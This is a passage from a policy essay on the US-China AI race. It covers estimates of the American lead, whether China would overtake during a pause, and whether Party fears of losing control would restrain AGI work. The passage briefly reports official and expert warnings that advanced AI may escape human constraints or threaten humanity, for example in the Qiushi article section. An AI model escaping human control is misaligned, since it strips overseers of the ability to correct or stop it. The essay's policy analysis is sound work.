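The choice of tests matters as much. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that it could narrow the gap to "weeks". Four days later, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model had scored 32.2 percent on hacking tests, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models.

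*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), compares Kimi K3 with earlier American models and puts it one to two months behind on the firm Artificial Analysis's index and about five months behind on Epoch's scale. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to short programming tasks and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job by itself, and Kimi K3 is good at these. Epoch's scale covers a wider range of tests and adjusts for how hard each one is.

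| Estimate | Models compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models from any country, against closed ones | 4 months on average |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
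| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch's scale | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Several leading Chinese developers release their models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters. The open-weight figure is therefore a rough proxy for China's position.

Western experts generally put the U.S. lead at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, September 2026). That seems about right for general ability. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

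The newest figures are mixed. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months, attributing it to export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched an American one within 93 days. It still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index.

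### The reaction in the United States

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips if a leading model could be made for $5.6 million. That figure could not justify the fear because it left out most of what DeepSeek had spent. Reasoning models also use more computing for each answer, which adds to the demand for chips.

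The day before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. The analogy is inexact, because the Soviet Union reached orbit before the United States, while DeepSeek reproduced something OpenAI had already shown. But the comparison brought back the Cold War alarm that Toner, Xiao and Ding had warned against. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

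Trump was already turning against AI regulation when R1 came out. He revoked President Biden's order on AI safety that day, 20 January, and ordered a new AI plan three days later, before the market fell. But R1 gave opponents of regulation a better argument. OpenAI used it in a March 2025 submission to the White House about the plan, writing that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It also asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws and protect their right to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI stood to gain from both, but its description of the lead was closer to the truth than the essay's.

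In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had "Winning the Race" in its title, the administration called for removing federal rules that hinder AI and steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. It also called for stricter enforcement of export controls, so it had not concluded from R1 that the controls were useless. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is therefore partly a result of the government's own alarm about the race.

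By September 2026, concern about AI's dangers had grown enough that people asked whether Trump and Xi might agree on the pace of development when Xi visited Washington. Volz and Metz reported low expectations of any serious agreement. Both governments saw the AI race as decisive for military and economic power, and each deeply mistrusted the other.

### Whether a follower overtakes when the leader pauses

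Now that the US lead is only about six months, people who favour regulation can no longer say that China is too far behind to matter. They have to argue that China wouldn't necessarily overtake the US if the US paused.

Toner made that argument a month after R1 in the podcast interview *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (Greenberg, 2025). She agreed that China was right behind the United States and called it a fast follower. But she thought people wrongly pictured two cars on a racetrack, where any hesitation lets the second car pass. She compared the leader to someone hiking through a snowy forest, who has to find the path and tread down the snow for those behind. Catching up is easier than going ahead, so a follower can be close without being about to take over.

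The record since 2023 fits this. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's scale up to December 2025 was American, though Chinese labs came close. The slow period after GPT-4 is the nearest thing to a test. The top score rose only from 126, set by GPT-4 in March 2023, to 130, set by the American company Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. No Chinese lab took the lead in those 15 months. But this was not a pause, because American labs were still working hard throughout, and the margins of error on the early scores are wide.

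In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, its strongest model. Scaling01 projects that, if their trends on Epoch's scale continue, Moonshot and Z.ai would reach the same level almost nine months later, with a plausible range of about seven to twelve months. By this rough calculation, American labs would probably still have been ahead if they had paused at that level for six months, but a year's pause would probably have eliminated their lead.

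That assumes Chinese labs would keep up their speed while the Americans stood still. If they depend on American models for direction or for distillation, they would slow down, and the lead would last longer. This is the essay's old slipstream argument, which nobody has tested. R1 is a reason to be cautious about it. DeepSeek worked out its own method knowing little more than that one existed, so a Chinese lab that caught up might be able to go on alone, though with much less computing power.

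Toner's argument also covers only the most advanced models. She thought how well a country uses AI mattered more for military power and economic growth, and she cited Ding's view that the United States is better at this. When Greenberg asked where the American advantage was already visible, she couldn't name a field in which the difference was large.

How much the United States would lose also depends on whether it delays releases or training. Scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 looked so close partly because American labs were holding back their strongest models. A rule that delayed only releases would make the public gap look smaller while American labs kept training and using better models, but a rule that stopped training would reduce their actual lead.

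## Whether the Party's need for control would keep it from racing

Any estimate of how long an American lead would last during a pause assumes that Chinese labs would keep working. The willingness claim is that the Party would hold them back from AGI for its own reasons. If so, the United States could slow down at little risk, even with a lead of only a few months.

The argument needs five premises:

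1. The Party puts staying in power ahead of its other goals.
2. AGI could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, and this could escape the Party's control or displace it.
3. Party leaders believe this.
4. They can make Chinese labs stop.
5. Their fear of losing to the United States does not outweigh their fear of the technology.

The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a pause. He told CNBC in late 2024 that the Chinese government would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States didn't exist, because "they want to be in control". Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* reproduces the interview. Tegmark called the contest between the two countries a "suicide race", since developers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He hoped that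 each government would restrain its own companies for its own protection, and that the two would then press other countries to join a moratorium.

Tegmark's argument is about the Party's interests, so it predicts the Party's behavior only if its leaders see those interests as he does. His evidence that they might is a story he heard from Elon Musk.

### Musk's warning and China's first AI rules

According to Tegmark, Musk described a high-level meeting with Chinese officials in early 2023. Musk told them that if someone built AGI, the superintelligence would control China instead of the Party. The officials reacted strongly, and some had never considered the possibility. Less than a month later, Tegmark said, China issued its first AI regulations.

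The last part is wrong. China's rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in their feeds, took effect in March 2022. Its rules for AI-generated text, images and video followed in January 2023. Tegmark was probably thinking of the first rules written for chatbots, which the CAC published in draft on 11 April 2023. A meeting in March could have come less than a month before that draft, but Musk's well-publicised trip to Beijing that year began on 30 May, seven weeks after it.

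The content of the rules also doesn't fit the idea that officials feared a machine might replace the Party. Officials with that fear would presumably restrict building such machines, but the April draft dealt mainly with what chatbots tell the public, and the final Interim Measures would let a lab train even a superintelligence for internal use without registering it.

Musk may still have given the warning, and it may have made an impression. But if some senior officials hadn't thought of the danger before 2023, fear of it can't have shaped much Chinese policy up to then.

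Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule. She said similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do at home. The internet is a good precedent for the Party's behavior but a weaker one for the technology. The Party controlled the internet by blocking sites and making companies police their users, whereas Tegmark argues that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Schaefer's forecast therefore depends on Chinese leaders believing that they could control AGI.

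### The LessWrong dispute

In 2025 a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the dangers of AI, accused the community of having been confidently wrong about China. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collected old predictions as evidence. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the race to AGI, had seen "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". A user called Eva_B had written that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete with the United States on AGI. The post also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence. According to a commenter's summary, Yudkowsky thought the Party would, for selfish reasons, prefer narrow AI it could control to general AI.

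The post's author thought DeepSeek had refuted all these predictions, and suspected that many members had supported a pause because they believed only Western labs mattered. DeepSeek's success does count against Eva_B's remark about resources, but it has little bearing on what the Party would choose to do about AGI, which was Yudkowsky's subject.

Several replies made this distinction. The journalist Garrison Lovely said the post, which had also quoted him, had left out the context of his remarks. He had been writing about a 793-page report from a commission that advises Congress. One of the commissioners had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, and Lovely had found no evidence for this in the report. He had explicitly not claimed that China wasn't racing. He wrote that DeepSeek's models were impressive, but that they hadn't moved the frontier and didn't show that "China" was racing.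 He thought the United States wasn't racing either, although some American companies were. He did think DeepSeek had made the Party more interested in AGI.

The author pressed Lovely on what would change his mind. Lovely proposed looking for a dramatic step, such as a government gathering large amounts of computing power into projects that it owns or has under contract. His example came from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters in which China sends over 80 percent of its new AI chips to a site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and a single collective uses almost half of the country's AI computing power.

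The author replied that Chinese labs had caught up without any such programme. "Caught up" was an exaggeration, but the objection has some merit. American labs built the most capable models in the world without a state programme, so a Chinese lab might reach AGI without one too. Lovely's test would detect a crash programme run from Beijing. Nothing in China resembles one so far, since the leading developers compete fiercely with one another and Z.ai has sold shares to the public. But the absence of a crash programme doesn't mean that Beijing would stop a lab that was getting close to AGI, and anyone who uses the willingness claim to justify an American pause must assume that it would.

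Leahy answered that his remark had been accurate when he made it. Two years earlier, he said, only American companies had been driving the race, and others had since joined. He compared the criticism to blaming someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. This is a fair defence of his forecast, but it weakens the willingness claim. If two years of American racing were enough to draw Chinese developers in, the Party's fear of losing control did little to restrain them.

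Another commenter asked for evidence that Chinese labs or the Party wanted AGI, rather than just useful AI that kept up with the West. The author pointed to the quality of the Chinese models, but that doesn't settle the question. Better evidence has come out since, and the evidence about Party leaders differs from the evidence about the labs.

### What Party leaders expect and fear

Toner, by then the head of CSET, told Rob Wiblin on his podcast in September 2025 that governments agreed very little on what AGI is, whether it might come soon or whether it would be good. According to the episode's summary, she saw little evidence that Chinese leaders shared Silicon Valley's conviction that AGI was imminent. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, Washington sent some of its best AI policy experts, while Beijing, she said, sent specialists on America who knew almost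 nothing about AI. In another interview, ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she recalled a discussion whose Chinese organisers couldn't agree whether to focus only on superintelligence.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, gave a similar account a year later to Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*. Sheehan said AI is "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most, but they see it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Their biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", promotes AI in manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. Americans read every new result as a sign of whether AGI is near, but China's leaders don't. Even so, the English introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, describes Xi's belief that AI can fix the country's problems as "no less messianic" than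 the American pursuit of superintelligence.

All this counts against both the picture of a Chinese government racing to AGI and the willingness claim. A leader who doesn't expect AGI soon has no reason to race towards it or to stop a company that is trying to build it. If Chinese leaders came to expect AGI within a few years, they might become afraid of it, as Tegmark hopes, or they might start racing.

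There is plenty of evidence that the Party puts its own rule first. In a September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Puel (2026) introduces a French translation of the article in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* and observes that the Party worries most about its hold on politics. But the dangers Chen described, such as rumours, hacking and espionage, come largely from people who use AI against the state. A government can respond by policing users, without giving up more capable models.

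The Party's confidence in its power may also make it less afraid of AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by unplugging it, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. Under the willingness claim, the Party's need for control is a reason to avoid AGI, but that need has also given the Party powerful tools, and leaders who trust those tools may think they can manage AGI as well.

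### What the labs want

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI and that Moonshot's goal is AGI and globalisation. Other labs talk on earnings calls about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously. But in May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a closed-door meeting with investors, and Thompson writes that a leaked transcript shows he is devoted to building AGI. Liang had a reason to impress the investors, but his earlier indifference to quick profits makes his remarks easier to believe.

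CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that Alibaba had publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence by October 2025. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and thinks Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to depend on robots and experience of the physical world. Many Americans expect a sudden leap driven by software. Anyone who expects the slower route has less reason to worry about a sudden loss of control.

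Chorzempa also said that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on security and alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. This is a reason to doubt they would voluntarily hold back for safety.

The Party could probably make Chinese AI companies stop, as its treatment of Ant Group and its control over DeepSeek's staff suggest. But officials guard DeepSeek as a national asset, which they probably wouldn't do if they feared what it was trying to build. They would also have to know about a dangerous project to stop it in time, and the registration rules wouldn't reveal one that a company kept secret.

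### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require cooperation with China. Musk and Altman agreed with him. Two days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

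Guo's answer depended partly on who was asking. Amodei's essay had described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, and *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting standards. In *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". A joint pause would also have kept China in second place while export controls stayed in force.

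Xi visited Washington later that month. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) lists two results announced by the White House: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither side agreed to slow anything down. Xi said that AI must be kept under human control. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and afterwards he said he still intended to outpace China. Because Trump opposed a slowdown, the summit couldn't show whether Xi would have accepted one.

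China also published the third version of its AI safety framework that September. The framework names loss of control as a risk, as Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, pointed out in an interview with Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*. Miailhe said that the race had to slow down, and that this would take an agreement between China and the United States on what not to do, since nobody has much incentive to slow down alone. China Youth Daily's website republished the interview, so Chinese media could at least print the case for a slowdown.

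### The Qiushi article

The strongest official warning came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. "Intelligence explosion" usually means a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI, though some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence.

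*Qiushi* often prints Xi's speeches, which officials treat as guidance, but Xi didn't write this article. It quotes his July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, though the quoted passages mention only governance challenges and keeping AI safe and controllable, not human survival. An article in *Qiushi* has to be acceptable to the Party's leadership, so officials and scholars can infer that they may discuss the subject in these terms, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

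According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, though others may read it as only the journal's own view. Qiushi's website repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter piece that kept the dangers and left out the remedies. The repetition makes it unlikely that the sentence was published by accident.

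Qing Yuan wanted better tools for detecting risks, room for industry to experiment, and safety "red lines" that the article didn't define. It didn't propose a slowdown. Because governments distrust one another, the article proposed that they start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It also attacked unnamed countries for imposing export controls.

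The article is the best evidence so far that people close to the leadership take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. But it describes a danger to humanity, not to Party rule, and says that no country can handle such risks alone. Tegmark expected the Party to hold back by itself, even without an American rival. Someone who accepts Qing Yuan's reasoning would more naturally seek an agreement and keep developing AI until there was one.

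### Joint guardrails

Trump and Xi met again three days after the article came out, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. A promise about military decisions would limit how armies use AI, but it wouldn't stop labs from building AGI as fast as they liked.

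An agreement to limit development would also face distrust. Toner told Wiblin that many American diplomats remember 2015, when Xi promised President Obama that China would stop stealing companies' trade secrets. She said the consensus is that the theft resumed within months.

Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, finds a more hopeful precedent in climate policy. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers began to take climate change seriously in the late 2000s and now sincerely believe in the danger, since a country worried only about energy security wouldn't try so hard to move away from its own abundant coal. Chan thinks AI safety could likewise become a priority if officials see it as a domestic problem instead of a foreign demand. The *Qiushi* article could be an early step in that direction. But acting on climate change also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and created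 a huge export industry in solar panels and batteries. Slowing down AI would bring no comparable economic reward, so fear of its dangers would have to be strong enough to change policy by itself.
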